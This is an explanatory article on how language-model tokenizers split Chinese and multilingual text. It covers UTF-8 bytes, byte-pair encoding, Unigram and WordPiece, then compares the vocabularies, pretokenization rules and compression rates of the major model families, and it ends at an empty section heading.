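# How tokenizers of different language models handle Chinese and multilingual text

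## How a tokenizer cuts text, and what is different about Chinese

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, is a program that predicts text piece by piece. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which the model handles as single units. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each developer can choose a different vocabulary, and the vocabularies differ a good deal for Chinese. The same two Chinese characters may be one token for one model and two or even five tokens for another.

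Each entry in a vocabulary has a number. For example, the tokenizer of a Chinese version of BERT, an early language model from Google, turns the New Year greeting 蛇年大吉 (roughly "great luck in the Year of the Snake") into 6026, 2399, 1920 and 1395, one number per character. The example comes from *To Merge or Not to Merge* (2025), an article on The Digital Orientalist, a blog about digital research in Asian studies. The numbers have no meaning in themselves. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model uses each number to look up a row in a table, and that the row holds the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. Everything the model learns about a token in isolation is in that row. To produce output, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability, the software picks one entry, and the tokenizer turns its number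 back into text.

Where a tokenizer splits a word determines what the model can reuse. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, splitting "dogs" into "dog" and "s" lets the model apply what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token instead, it has its own embedding, which has to represent both the animal and the plural.

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. They collect a sample of text (the tokenizer-training data), run an algorithm that picks tokens from it, and freeze the result. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018), which presents a widely used tokenizer library from Google, assumes this order, as does nearly all later work. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) notes that before the model sees any data, "its tokenizer has already determined how the data appears". A word that never occurs in the tokenizer-training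 data cannot become a token of its own, however often it appears in the model's training data. Changing the vocabulary afterwards is expensive because the model's embeddings belong to the old entries. According to The Digital Orientalist, a new tokenizer typically means training the whole model again from scratch.

### Characters as bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, gives each character a unique number, and UTF-8 is a rule for writing that number in bytes. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) defines the rule as an internet standard, and *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 98.5 percent of websites use it.

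UTF-8 does not treat all scripts alike. An English letter takes one byte. Most Cyrillic, Greek, Arabic and Hebrew letters take two. Chinese characters take three, and so do those of Thai, Tamil, Georgian and Devanagari (the script of Hindi), as *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists them. Most emoji and some very rare Chinese characters need four. The greeting therefore comes to twelve bytes:

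| Character | Pronunciation | Meaning | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 蛇 | shé | snake | 232 155 135 |
| 年 | nián | year | 229 185 180 |
| 大 | dà | great | 229 164 167 |
| 吉 | jí | luck | 229 144 137 |

Three of the four characters begin with 229 because of the layout of UTF-8, which *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) describes bit by bit. The first byte of a three-byte character starts with the bits 1110, which indicate that two more bytes follow, and each of those two starts with 10. That leaves 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 bits for the character's Unicode number. The number of 大 is 22,823, or 0101100100100111 in binary. Splitting this into groups of four, six and six bits and putting the fixed bits in front gives 11100101, 10100100 and 10100111, which are the bytes 229, 164 and 167.

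So the first byte holds only four bits of the character's identity. The 20,992 code points in Unicode's main block of Chinese characters share just six first bytes, 228 to 233. Byte 229 alone begins 4,096 characters. 年, 大 and 吉 all start with it because they are in the same range of Unicode, not because they have a common meaning or sound. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) points out that, as a result, a few first bytes appear far more often than other bytes in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. An algorithm that looks for frequent patterns will find these bytes.

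### Byte-pair encoding on four characters

Most current vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) brought it to language models. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not properly handle any others, which was a problem for languages with long compounds, such as German. BPE let these systems build rare words from smaller pieces in their vocabulary.

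Sennrich and colleagues started from characters. In Chinese and Japanese, this means that thousands of characters, most of them rare, fill vocabulary entries before any merging begins. In *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords*, Wang, Cho and Gu (2019) counted 7,900 different characters in a set of Japanese and English sentences, and the most common 2,400 covered 99.99 percent of the text. They started from bytes instead, as OpenAI had just done for GPT-2. This method, called byte-level BPE, has a starting vocabulary of 256 entries, one for each possible byte, which can represent any text in any script, though in long sequences.

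The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the tokenizer-training data, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds that token to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. GPT-2's tokenizer used 50,000 such merges.

Suppose the whole of the tokenizer-training data is 大吉大利, a wish for great luck and great profit. The last character, 利 (lì, "profit"), has the bytes 229 136 169, so the text begins as twelve tokens:

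229 164 167 229 144 137 229 164 167 229 136 169

Three pairs occur twice: 229+164, 164+167 and 167+229. The algorithm needs some rule for ties, and the sample code that Sennrich and colleagues printed takes whichever of the tied pairs it met first. By that rule the merges run as follows, with square brackets around a token of several bytes:

| Merge | Pairs that occur twice before the merge | Text after the merge | Tokens |
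|---|---|---|---|
| 229+164 | 229+164, 164+167, 167+229 | [229 164] 167 229 144 137 [229 164] 167 229 136 169 | 10 |
| [229 164]+167 | [229 164]+167, 167+229 | 大 229 144 137 大 229 136 169 | 8 |
| 大+229 | 大+229 | [大 229] 144 137 [大 229] 136 169 | 6 |

After two merges, 大 is a single token, as it should be. 吉 and 利 both begin with byte 229, so 大 followed by 229 is now the only pair that occurs twice, and the algorithm merges it next. The new token contains all of 大 and the first of another character's three bytes. The algorithm is working as designed, because it counts pairs and doesn't check where a character ends.

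In a real sample, which is much larger than these twelve bytes, exact ties among the most common pairs matter little, but shared first bytes matter more. The character after 大 in ordinary text is likely to start with one of six bytes, so a pair like 大+229 combines the counts of many different characters. Tokens containing part of a character, as 大+229 does, made up 46 to 51 percent of Wang and colleagues' Japanese-English vocabularies of 2,000 to 16,000 entries, and 35 percent at 32,000 entries. Those vocabularies are small by present standards, and the share for a current model has to be counted from that model's own vocabulary.

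The tie rule also affects which tokens enter the vocabulary. If the algorithm had merged 167+229 first, three merges would still have produced the same six tokens, but 大 on its own would never have entered the vocabulary. A later text with 大 at the end of a sentence would then need two or three tokens for that character.

The tokenizer cuts new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. The three merges above turn 蛇年大吉 into nine tokens: six single bytes for 蛇 and 年, then [大 229], then 144 and 137. In 大蛇, "great snake", 大 is a token by itself because 蛇 begins with 232, not 229. The model therefore receives a different token number for 大 depending on which character follows it.

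The vocabulary also keeps intermediate tokens. [229 164] stays in it even after being merged into 大. It still has some use, since 天 ("sky", 229 164 169) and 多 ("many", 229 164 154) begin with the same two bytes. Other intermediate tokens have no further use, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) traces many of the tokens that models have barely learned to such leftovers.

### Unigram and WordPiece

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced another algorithm, Unigram. BPE builds a vocabulary up from small units, whereas Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and shrinks it. The initial vocabulary contains all single characters and many frequent longer strings, and Unigram estimates a probability for each entry. It then calculates how much less likely the tokenizer's training data would become without each entry. It removes the entries that matter least (for example, a fifth of them), always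 keeping single characters, and repeats the process until the vocabulary is small enough. To cut a sentence, Unigram multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each possible cut and chooses the cut with the highest product. If 大吉 had a probability of 0.001, 大 of 0.01 and 吉 of 0.002, Unigram would keep 大吉 as one token, since 0.01 × 0.002 is only 0.00002. In Kudo's translation experiments, Unigram and BPE scored about the same, but Unigram can also supply several plausible cuts of one sentence, and training on varied cuts improved the translations.

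WordPiece, the algorithm of BERT, goes back to work on Japanese and Korean voice search, according to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026). It merges pairs as BPE does but ranks them differently. Google never released the training code, so the usual account, as in Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* (a lesson from the company that hosts most open models), is a reconstruction from published papers. By that account the score of a pair is

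score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b)),

which favours parts that seldom occur apart. The bytes of 大吉大利 show the difference, although BERT's own tokenizer starts from characters. The pair 229+164 occurs twice, but 229 occurs four times and 164 twice, for a score of 2/8. The pair 144+137, the tail of 吉, occurs only once, yet neither byte appears anywhere else, so it scores 1. WordPiece would take 144+137 first (it ties with 136+169, the tail of 利), while BPE starts with 229+164. WordPiece also cuts new text by another method. It stores no list of merges and simply takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what remains, a strategy that Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, call maximum matching. If at some point no entry matches, the entire word becomes a single "unknown" token.

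### Pretokenization and byte fallback

Before any of these algorithms starts merging, most tokenizers split the text by fixed rules, a step called pretokenization. No token may cross the boundaries it sets. The rules are usually a search pattern that looks for spaces, punctuation and digits. *LLBPE* (2026) mentions GPT-2's pattern as a typical one. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that "New York" can never be one token under such rules, however common it is, and that GPT-4's pattern splits long numbers into groups of three digits.

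In English these boundaries mostly fall between words, so merges stay inside words. In Chinese, a pattern that splits only at spaces and punctuation leaves the whole clause between two commas in one piece, and the merging algorithm treats it as one very long word. Any neighbouring characters in the clause may then end up in the same token. BERT avoids this by putting every Chinese character in its own piece, so no token can contain more than one Chinese character.

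A separate program could also split Chinese into words first. Kudo and Richardson built SentencePiece partly to make that step unnecessary. It can learn BPE or Unigram vocabularies from raw sentences and treats a space as one more symbol, so joining the tokens restores the text exactly as it was after an initial clean-up of variant character forms. They tested it on translation between English and Japanese, which, like Chinese, is written without spaces. Splitting the text into words beforehand raised the Japanese-to-English score by an insignificant 0.3 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and lowered the English-to-Japanese score by about 0.8. The test used one modest data set that contained no Chinese, but it gave developers little reason to add a word splitter for every language.

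A tokenizer that starts from characters may be unable to represent a character missing from its vocabulary. The tokenizer of Google's T5, for instance, cannot represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor choice for many programming languages. The common remedy is byte fallback. The vocabulary contains whole characters and longer strings, plus a token for each possible byte, and the tokenizer spells a missing character in bytes. A rare Chinese character then takes three tokens, but no token combines a whole character with part of the next, as [大 229] does.

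Firestone and colleagues sorted well-known models by this difference. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models up to Qwen3 and Llama 3 use byte-level vocabularies, while Llama 1 and 2, the early Mistral models and Gemma 1 to 3 use byte fallback. They knew of no experiment directly comparing the two designs. Not every tokenizer has a complete set of bytes to fall back on. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for testing tokenizers, notes that a popular software library leaves byte fallback off by default.

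### What Chinese writing asks of a tokenizer

Written Chinese puts no spaces between words, and what counts as a word is less clear than in English. Many words have one character, like 蛇 or 大. Many others have two, like 科技 (kējì, "technology") and 事物 (shìwù, "things"), and some have more, like 图书馆 (túshūguǎn, "library"). Most characters have their own meaning and also appear in many longer words. Linguists do not agree on a test that always distinguishes a two-character word from a phrase, and programs that split Chinese into words follow different conventions. The Digital Orientalist mentions scholars who date the first major spread of two-character words to the Eastern Zhou period, which ended in the third century BC.

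Chinese also has far more characters than English, which needs only 26 letters, in two cases. Wang and colleagues put the number of characters in scripts like Chinese and Japanese at over 50,000, with only a small portion in frequent use. A few thousand cover nearly all of a modern newspaper. The rest appear in names, classical texts and technical terms, where a tokenizer is most likely to split a character into bytes.

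Many characters also exist in two forms. The Chinese government introduced simplified characters in the 1950s. Mainland China and Singapore use them, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau keep the traditional ones. "To study" is 学 in simplified writing and 學 in traditional. Unicode encodes these as separate characters, with the UTF-8 bytes 229 173 166 and 229 173 184, and nothing in a tokenizer links the two unless a developer adds a conversion step. Many other characters were never simplified, so 蛇年大吉 is written the same way in both systems.

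Chinese can also be written in Latin letters. Pinyin, the standard system, spells the greeting *shé nián dà jí*, with accents for the four tones of Mandarin. People also write the tones as digits (*she2 nian2 da4 ji2*) or leave them out. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, a study that trains tokenizers on Chinese converted to pinyin, treats these as three separate conventions. Most people in mainland China type by entering pinyin and choosing characters from a menu, but Altıntaş and colleagues note that pinyin rarely appears in the text that trains models. Pinyin also drops information. Without tones, *ji* may stand for 吉 ("luck"), 鸡 ("chicken"), 机 ("machine") and dozens of other characters. Even without tone marks, the greeting takes 14 bytes in pinyin, including spaces, compared with 12 for the four characters.

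## What the vocabularies of the main model families contain

The vocabularies of the main model families range from 32,000 entries (Llama 2 and the first Mistral model) to about 256,000 (Gemma, Google's family of open models). Size alone gives little idea of how much Chinese a vocabulary contains. DeepSeek's vocabulary is half the size of Gemma's but has about 35,000 Chinese tokens, compared with about 21,000 in Gemma's.

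*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports these counts, which were made during a search for spam in the vocabularies. It also gives the number of spam tokens in each vocabulary and their percentage of all tokens with three or more Chinese characters. Dividing the number by the percentage gives the total of these long tokens. In DeepSeek's vocabulary, for example, 17 spam tokens are 0.17 percent of the long tokens, so there are about 10,000 long tokens.

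The table gives long tokens in brackets. The other columns draw mainly on Altıntaş and colleagues and on Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the source code of a library that reproduces several companies' tokenizers. "Whole" means pretokenization keeps an unbroken run of Chinese characters in one piece. "Whole, separate" means it also splits the run from neighbouring letters and punctuation. A dash means these works give no figure.

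| Family | Entries | Algorithm | Unicode normalization | Runs of Chinese characters | Chinese tokens (long ones) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3 | 50,257 | byte-level BPE | none | whole | – |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (cl100k) | 100,277 | byte-level BPE | none | whole | – |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, gpt-oss (o200k) | 200,019 | byte-level BPE | none | whole | – (1,660) |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 32,000 | BPE with byte fallback | none | whole | – |
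| Llama 3 | 128,256 | byte-level BPE | none | whole | doubtful, see below (100) |
| Llama 4 | about 202,000 | byte-level BPE | – | – | – |
| Qwen 1 to 3 | 151,643 | byte-level BPE | NFC | whole | 25,000 (4,800) |
| Qwen 3.6 | about 248,000 | BPE | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 128,000 | byte-level BPE | – | whole, separate | 35,000 (10,000) |
| GLM-4 | about 150,000 | byte-level BPE | – | – | 28,000 (7,600) |
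| Kimi K2 | about 160,000 | byte-level BPE | – | whole, separate | – |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | about 256,000 | BPE with byte fallback | none | whole | 21,000 (1,250) |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | BPE with byte fallback | – | whole | – |
| Mistral Nemo (Tekken) | about 131,000 | byte-level BPE | none | whole | – |
| Claude 1 and 2 | about 65,000 | BPE | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 and later | secret | secret | secret | secret | secret |

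Published sizes for the same vocabulary often differ slightly. Qwen 2.5 has 151,643 ordinary tokens. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* also counts 22 control tokens, which mark such things as the end of a document, for a total of 151,665. It notes that the model's settings file lists 151,936 because the developers padded the embedding table with unused rows.

### Published and secret vocabularies

Developers of open models publish their vocabularies because anyone who runs a model needs its tokenizer. Developers of closed models often publish theirs too, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate the bill. By August 2026, version 3.7.1 of the *tiktoken* library on Docs.rs contained 17 vocabularies from eight companies: OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Mistral, Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax.

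Anthropic is the main exception. It published the tokenizer of Claude 1 and 2 but introduced a new, closed one with Claude 3. Roberts, Han and Albanie could therefore only estimate where Claude 4.5 splits words in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026). The public evidence about Gemini's vocabulary comes from Gemma, whose vocabulary is a subset of it.

Developers often reuse a vocabulary across several versions of a model. Roberts and colleagues found one tokenizer in all of OpenAI's main models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, one in Qwen 1.5 to 3 and one in Claude 3 to 4.5. But a new version can also have a very different vocabulary. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) reports that Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their entries. Qwen's vocabulary has changed too. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* compares public vocabularies of up to 248,000 entries, about 100,000 more than Qwen 3 has, and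 Qwen 3.6 is the only model it lists that could have one that large.

### Vocabularies built on GPT-4's

Llama 3, Qwen and GLM-4 all started from cl100k, the vocabulary OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For Qwen, Alibaba added common Chinese characters and words, as well as words from other languages, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Qwen's vocabulary has about 51,000 more entries than cl100k. For GLM-4, Zhipu learned Chinese and multilingual tokens separately and merged them with cl100k. For Llama 3, Meta copied cl100k's 100,000 merges and added 27,744 of its own, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues noticed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024).

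These families therefore split English text into tokens in much the same way. Roberts and colleagues counted 15 tokens in "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" with both the GPT-4 and Llama 3 tokenizers. The families differ on Chinese because nearly all the Chinese tokens are in the added part of the vocabulary.

This history casts doubt on the 43,000 Chinese tokens that Zhang and colleagues report for Llama 3. Even if all of Meta's additions were Chinese, more than 15,000 Chinese tokens would have to come from cl100k, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that only 3.2 percent of the text used to train cl100k was in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues' own percentages also imply that Llama 3 has only about 100 long Chinese tokens. It seems more likely that the true number is 4,300 and a decimal point was misplaced.

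### The language mix

The tokenizers of the first Llama and Mistral 7B both have 32,000 entries and use the same kind of algorithm, so differences between them are mostly due to the training text each developer chose. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compares the two on 1,997 sentences translated into many languages. The Chinese sentences averaged 61.4 tokens with Llama and 48.1 with Mistral.

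Nearly all of that gap comes from characters missing from Llama's vocabulary. Both tokenizers encode a missing character as three single-byte tokens, which made up 48 percent of Llama's output and 20 percent of Mistral's. That is about ten missing characters per sentence for Llama and three for Mistral. Each takes two more tokens than a character in the vocabulary, so Llama's seven additional missing characters account for about 13 tokens of the gap.

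Mistral's better coverage of Chinese left less room in the vocabulary for some other languages, since the number of entries is fixed. Its tokenizer needed 25 percent fewer tokens than Llama's for Korean and 35 percent fewer for Telugu, but 4 to 9 percent more for German, French, Spanish and Russian.

DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3, each with a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, show a similar trade-off between languages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokenizer of Trinity, an American open model, with others on C4, a collection of web pages. On Chinese pages, DeepSeek's tokenizer averaged 1.54 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 1.29. On Korean pages, DeepSeek's averaged 1.47 and Llama 3's averaged 1.68.

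### Working out the mix from the merges

Developers seldom say what text they trained a tokenizer on. Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate it from the published list of merges. At each step, BPE merges the most frequent pair, so the order of the merges reflects how common each pair was in the training text, and common pairs differ between English and Chinese.

Suppose a tokenizer learned from English and Chinese only, with a share α of English. Take some invented counts. In a sample of English, the pair t+h occurs 30 times per thousand bytes. In a sample of Chinese, the pair 239+188, which begins the Chinese comma, occurs 20 times. Neither pair occurs in the other language. If the tokenizer merged t+h first, then

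30α ≥ 20(1 − α),

so α is at least 0.4. If the English pair i+n, with 18 occurrences, came after 239+188, then 20(1 − α) ≥ 18α, and α is at most 0.53. Two merges have already narrowed the English share to between 40 and 53 percent.

The full method does this for thousands of merges and more than a hundred languages at once. Let αᵢ be the share of language i, and cᵢ(p) the number of times pair p occurs in a sample of that language after all earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair m at this step, then for every other pair p

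Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p).

The samples never exactly match the developer's text, so some of these inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues allow each inequality to be violated by some amount and use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that minimize the total violation.

The method's typical error was about 0.01 percentage points on test tokenizers trained on known random mixtures of 112 languages. When the tokenizers were trained on web pages but the counts came from Wikipedia, the error with ten languages was about 1.7 points. The second figure is the better guide to commercial tokenizers, because nobody outside the companies that made them knows what kind of text they were trained on.

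The estimates fit much of what the table shows. About 99 percent of GPT-2's tokenizer-training data was English, while 63 percent of the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was code. The estimated share of Chinese in the first Llama's data was 0.0 percent, which explains why its tokenizer encodes so many Chinese characters as bytes. The tokens Meta added for Llama 3 came from data that was 48 percent non-English. The data for Claude 1 and 2 was 58 percent code, 39 percent English and 4 percent everything else.

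GPT-4o's data was 39 percent non-English, spread over at least 68 languages. French had the largest non-English share, at 2.9 percent, and Hindi had the eighth largest, at 1.4 percent. Chinese was not among the top eight, so its share was no more than about 1.4 percent. OpenAI doubled its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but Chinese received only a small part of the added vocabulary.

### Vocabulary size

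A larger vocabulary can store more words whole, but BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so each later entry saves fewer tokens than the ones before it. The *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese-English model, compares five tokenizers by average bytes per token. Dividing the Chinese figures by three gives roughly the number of characters per token.

| Tokenizer | Entries | Bytes per token, Chinese | Bytes per token, English |
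|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 1.87 | 3.78 |
| ChatGLM2 (an early GLM) | 64,794 | 3.54 | 4.02 |
| Baichuan2 | 125,696 | 3.64 | 4.12 |
| MiniCPM | 122,753 | 3.73 | 4.14 |
| Megrez | 120,000 | 5.02 | 4.28 |

Baichuan2, from another Chinese company, has almost twice as many entries as ChatGLM2, but its tokens cover only 3 percent more Chinese text on average. Megrez's tokenizer has slightly fewer entries than Baichuan2's or MiniCPM's, but its tokens cover at least a third more Chinese text than theirs. Its developers followed the design of Qwen2's tokenizer but left out tokens for languages other than Chinese and English, and sharply raised the share of Chinese in the tokenizer's training data. They also chose the test text, which may resemble that training data, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

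These tokenizers differ in both training data and vocabulary size, but Sirovatka and colleagues varied only the size. BPE adds one merge at a time, so the first 131,000 entries of a 200,000-entry vocabulary are the same as those of a 131,000-entry vocabulary trained on the same data. This meant the researchers could train one large vocabulary and shorten it. The full 200,000-entry vocabulary produced fewer tokens than the shorter versions, with the largest reductions for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and French. Extra entries therefore help Chinese, provided the training data contains enough Chinese text for some of those entries to be Chinese.

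A developer can also reserve part of the vocabulary for Chinese. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model with a vocabulary of only 65,029 entries, whose Chinese part the developers trained separately. By the developers' own measurements, the tokenizer is competitive with other bilingual tokenizers on Chinese and English. A small vocabulary suits a small model because each entry needs its own row in the embedding table, which takes up a larger share of a small model's parameters.

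### How a whole phrase becomes one token

Most of the pretokenization rules in the table of families include the search pattern \p{L}+, which matches one or more letters in a row. Unicode counts Chinese characters as letters, so the pattern matches a whole run of Chinese text up to the next space, digit or punctuation mark. A copy of OpenAI's code on Glama, a software directory, has the same pattern for cl100k. The pattern for GPT-4o separates some capital and small letters, but Chinese characters have no case, so it doesn't split runs of them.

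The Digital Orientalist used a test sentence by the Hong Kong novelist Dung Kai-cheung, 他是学科技的,他不相信神秘和超自然的事物 ("He studied electronics and didn't believe in esoteric or supernatural things"). By the published rules, it splits into these pieces before any merging begins:

| Rule | Pieces |
|---|---|
| BERT | every character by itself |
| GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen | 他是学科技的 / ,他不相信神秘和超自然的事物 |
| DeepSeek | 他是学科技的 / , / 他不相信神秘和超自然的事物 |

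The second piece in the middle row consists of a comma and 13 Chinese characters, and any frequent string within it may become a token.

A guide to Qwen's tokenizer on Mintlify, a documentation site, happens to show the process step by step. It explains how users can add tokens of their own by supplying phrases with made-up frequencies. Among them are 一只猫 ("a cat"), with a frequency of 100, and three sentences: 我是一只猫 ("I am a cat"), 你是一只猫 ("you are a cat") and 他是一只猫 ("he is a cat"), with frequencies of 20, 10 and 5. Qwen's vocabulary already contains 一只 ("one", with the counting word for animals) and 是一 ("is a"). The program then learns these merges:

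| Merge | Frequency | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 一只 + 猫 | 100 | 一只猫 |
| 只 + 猫 | 35 | 只猫 |
| 是一 + 只猫 | 35 | 是一只猫 |
| 我 + 是一只猫 | 20 | 我是一只猫 |

The second merge is necessary because the older merge 是一 applies first in the three sentences, so 一 can no longer merge with 只. After four merges, "I am a cat" is a single token. Two more merges produce "you are a cat" and "he is a cat". The program rejects another phrase on the list, 夸张的 比喻手法 ("exaggerated metaphor"), because someone typed a space in the middle and the pretokenization rule splits it there.

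The same thing happens in commercial vocabularies when a phrase is common enough in the data. GPT-4o has a single token for the nine characters 给主人留下些什么吧, roughly "leave something for the owner", and nearly half of its long Chinese tokens come from spam and similar text. Developers can prevent this by limiting token length. SentencePiece allows up to 16 characters per token by default, and Index SLM's developers lowered the limit to five for Chinese, reasoning that a Chinese character holds more information than a Latin letter.

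DeepSeek's rule differs from GPT-4's in how it splits text where a run of Chinese characters begins or ends. GPT-4's rule treats Chinese characters like Latin letters, so the string AI模型 ("AI model") stays in one piece, and a token could contain the end of one script and the start of the other. It also lets one space or punctuation mark join the letters that follow, as the comma does in the table above. DeepSeek's rule first cuts out every run of Chinese characters and Japanese kana, so its tokens can't mix Chinese with Latin letters or with a comma. Sirovatka and colleagues adopted DeepSeek's rule and extended it to Korean, Thai and several other scripts so that merges would form within each script independently.

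### Normalization

Unicode can encode some characters in more than one way. The letter á, as in *nián*, may be one code point or a plain *a* followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen but have different bytes, so they produce different tokens. Normalization converts such variants into one form before the tokenizer splits the text.

Qwen converts text to a standard form called NFC, which joins letters and accents where it can, while GPT-4o does not normalize text. NFC also changes a few Chinese characters. For example, Unicode has three duplicates of 樂 ("music"), taken from a Korean standard. NFC replaces them with the ordinary character, whose bytes are 230 168 130. Without normalization, one of the duplicates reaches the tokenizer as 239 164 148, and the tokenizer treats it as an unrelated character. Such duplicates are rare in Chinese text, so of the four causes of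 difference, normalization matters least for ordinary sentences.

XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, uses a stronger form, NFKC, which also replaces characters that look different but have a similar function. It changes the wide Chinese comma into an English comma and the superscript ² into 2, and the tokenizer can't restore the originals. Neither form changes traditional characters into simplified ones.

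### Why the largest vocabulary is not the most compact

Two studies each compared tokenizers on the same Chinese text. Sirovatka and colleagues measured characters per token on web pages, where a higher number means more compact tokenization. Altıntaş and colleagues measured fertility (tokens per word) on FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences, where a lower number means more compact tokenization. BLOOM, in the second row, is a multilingual model from an international research project.

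| Tokenizer | Entries | Chinese tokens | Characters per token, web pages | Tokens per word, translated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 128,000 | 35,000 | 1.54 | – |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 30,000 | – | 1.16 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,643 | 25,000 | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 21,000 | – | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o, gpt-oss | 200,019 | – | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | – | 1.29 | 1.49 |
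| Mistral Nemo | about 131,000 | – | – | 1.64 |
| Trinity | 200,000 | – | 1.38 | – |

At these rates, a web page of 1,000 characters takes about 650 tokens with DeepSeek's tokenizer, 680 with gpt-oss's, 690 with Qwen 3's, 725 with Trinity's and 775 with Llama 3's. DeepSeek's tokenizer uses the fewest tokens, although its vocabulary is one of the two smallest of the five.

The number of Chinese tokens in a vocabulary predicts the results better than its total size does. On the translated sentences, BLOOM, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 rank in order of how many Chinese tokens they have, and Gemma 2 comes last even though its vocabulary is the largest of the three. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's entries are Chinese, compared with about a sixth of Qwen's and a twelfth of Gemma's. The rest of Gemma's entries are for other languages and code, and don't help encode Chinese sentences.

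Trinity's case is similar. Its tokenizer has 200,000 entries and separates Chinese runs the way DeepSeek's does, and it was the most compact of the five on English. Sirovatka and colleagues attribute its weaker result on Chinese to having had to train the tokenizer before they finished collecting the model's multilingual text. As a result, languages other than English made up a smaller share of the tokenizer's training data than of the model's.

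Qwen 3 needs 16 percent fewer tokens per word than GPT-4o on the translated sentences, but the two are almost level on web pages, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. This is probably partly because Qwen makes every digit a separate token, while GPT-4o can put up to three digits in one, and web pages are full of dates, prices and telephone numbers. Spam may also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues found that 2 to 3 percent of the Chinese text in a related web collection was polluted, and GPT-4o has single tokens for many spam phrases. Nobody has measured how much either factor contributes.

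The number of characters per token therefore depends on the kind of text. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) tested five tokenizers on Chinese translations of 23 software bug reports and found between 1.96 and 2.72 characters per token, above the 1.29 to 1.54 for web pages. Bug reports contain a lot of code and many English names, and a token usually covers more Latin letters than Chinese characters. The Chinese reports took 15 percent more tokens than the English originals with cl100k, but 8 percent fewer with the tokenizer of ChatGLM3, an early GLM model.

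## Where tokenizers put the boundaries between Chinese words

Many tokens in current vocabularies cross Chinese word boundaries because Chinese text doesn't mark where one word ends and the next begins. The number depends on what counts as a word, which people disagree about.

For a linguist, a word is the smallest unit of language that a speaker can use independently. For a segmenter (a program that splits Chinese text into words), it is usually an entry in a dictionary. To become a token, a string only needs parts that often appeared next to each other in the tokenizer's training data. 科技 ("technology") meets all three definitions. But DeepSeek's vocabulary also has the token 的事物, a grammatical particle joined to the word for "things", which a linguist would not consider a word and a dictionary would not list.

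*词法分析与词性标注* ("Lexical analysis and part-of-speech tagging"), a set of course slides from Shandong University, discusses China's national segmentation standard, GB 13715, and points to two unclear boundaries. The first is between a word and a part of a word. In the newspaper dateline 新华社25日讯 ("Xinhua News Agency, 25th"), 讯 ("news") stands alone but normally occurs inside longer words. The second is between a word and a phrase. 鸭蛋 ("duck egg"), 湖边 ("lakeside") and 担水 ("carry water") could each be one word or two. Chinese has no spelling convention to settle such cases, as English does by putting a space in "duck egg" but not in "lakeside".

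The slides also list rules for segmenters, some described as flexible. One is to keep frequent combinations together, so 关门 ("close the door") is a single unit. Another is to separate a name from the common noun after it, so 京沪铁路 ("Beijing–Shanghai railway") becomes two units. The best-known test collections come from Peking University, Microsoft, Academia Sinica in Taiwan and City University of Hong Kong. Each follows its own guidelines, and papers such as *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025) report a separate score for each.

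### Characters that could belong to either word

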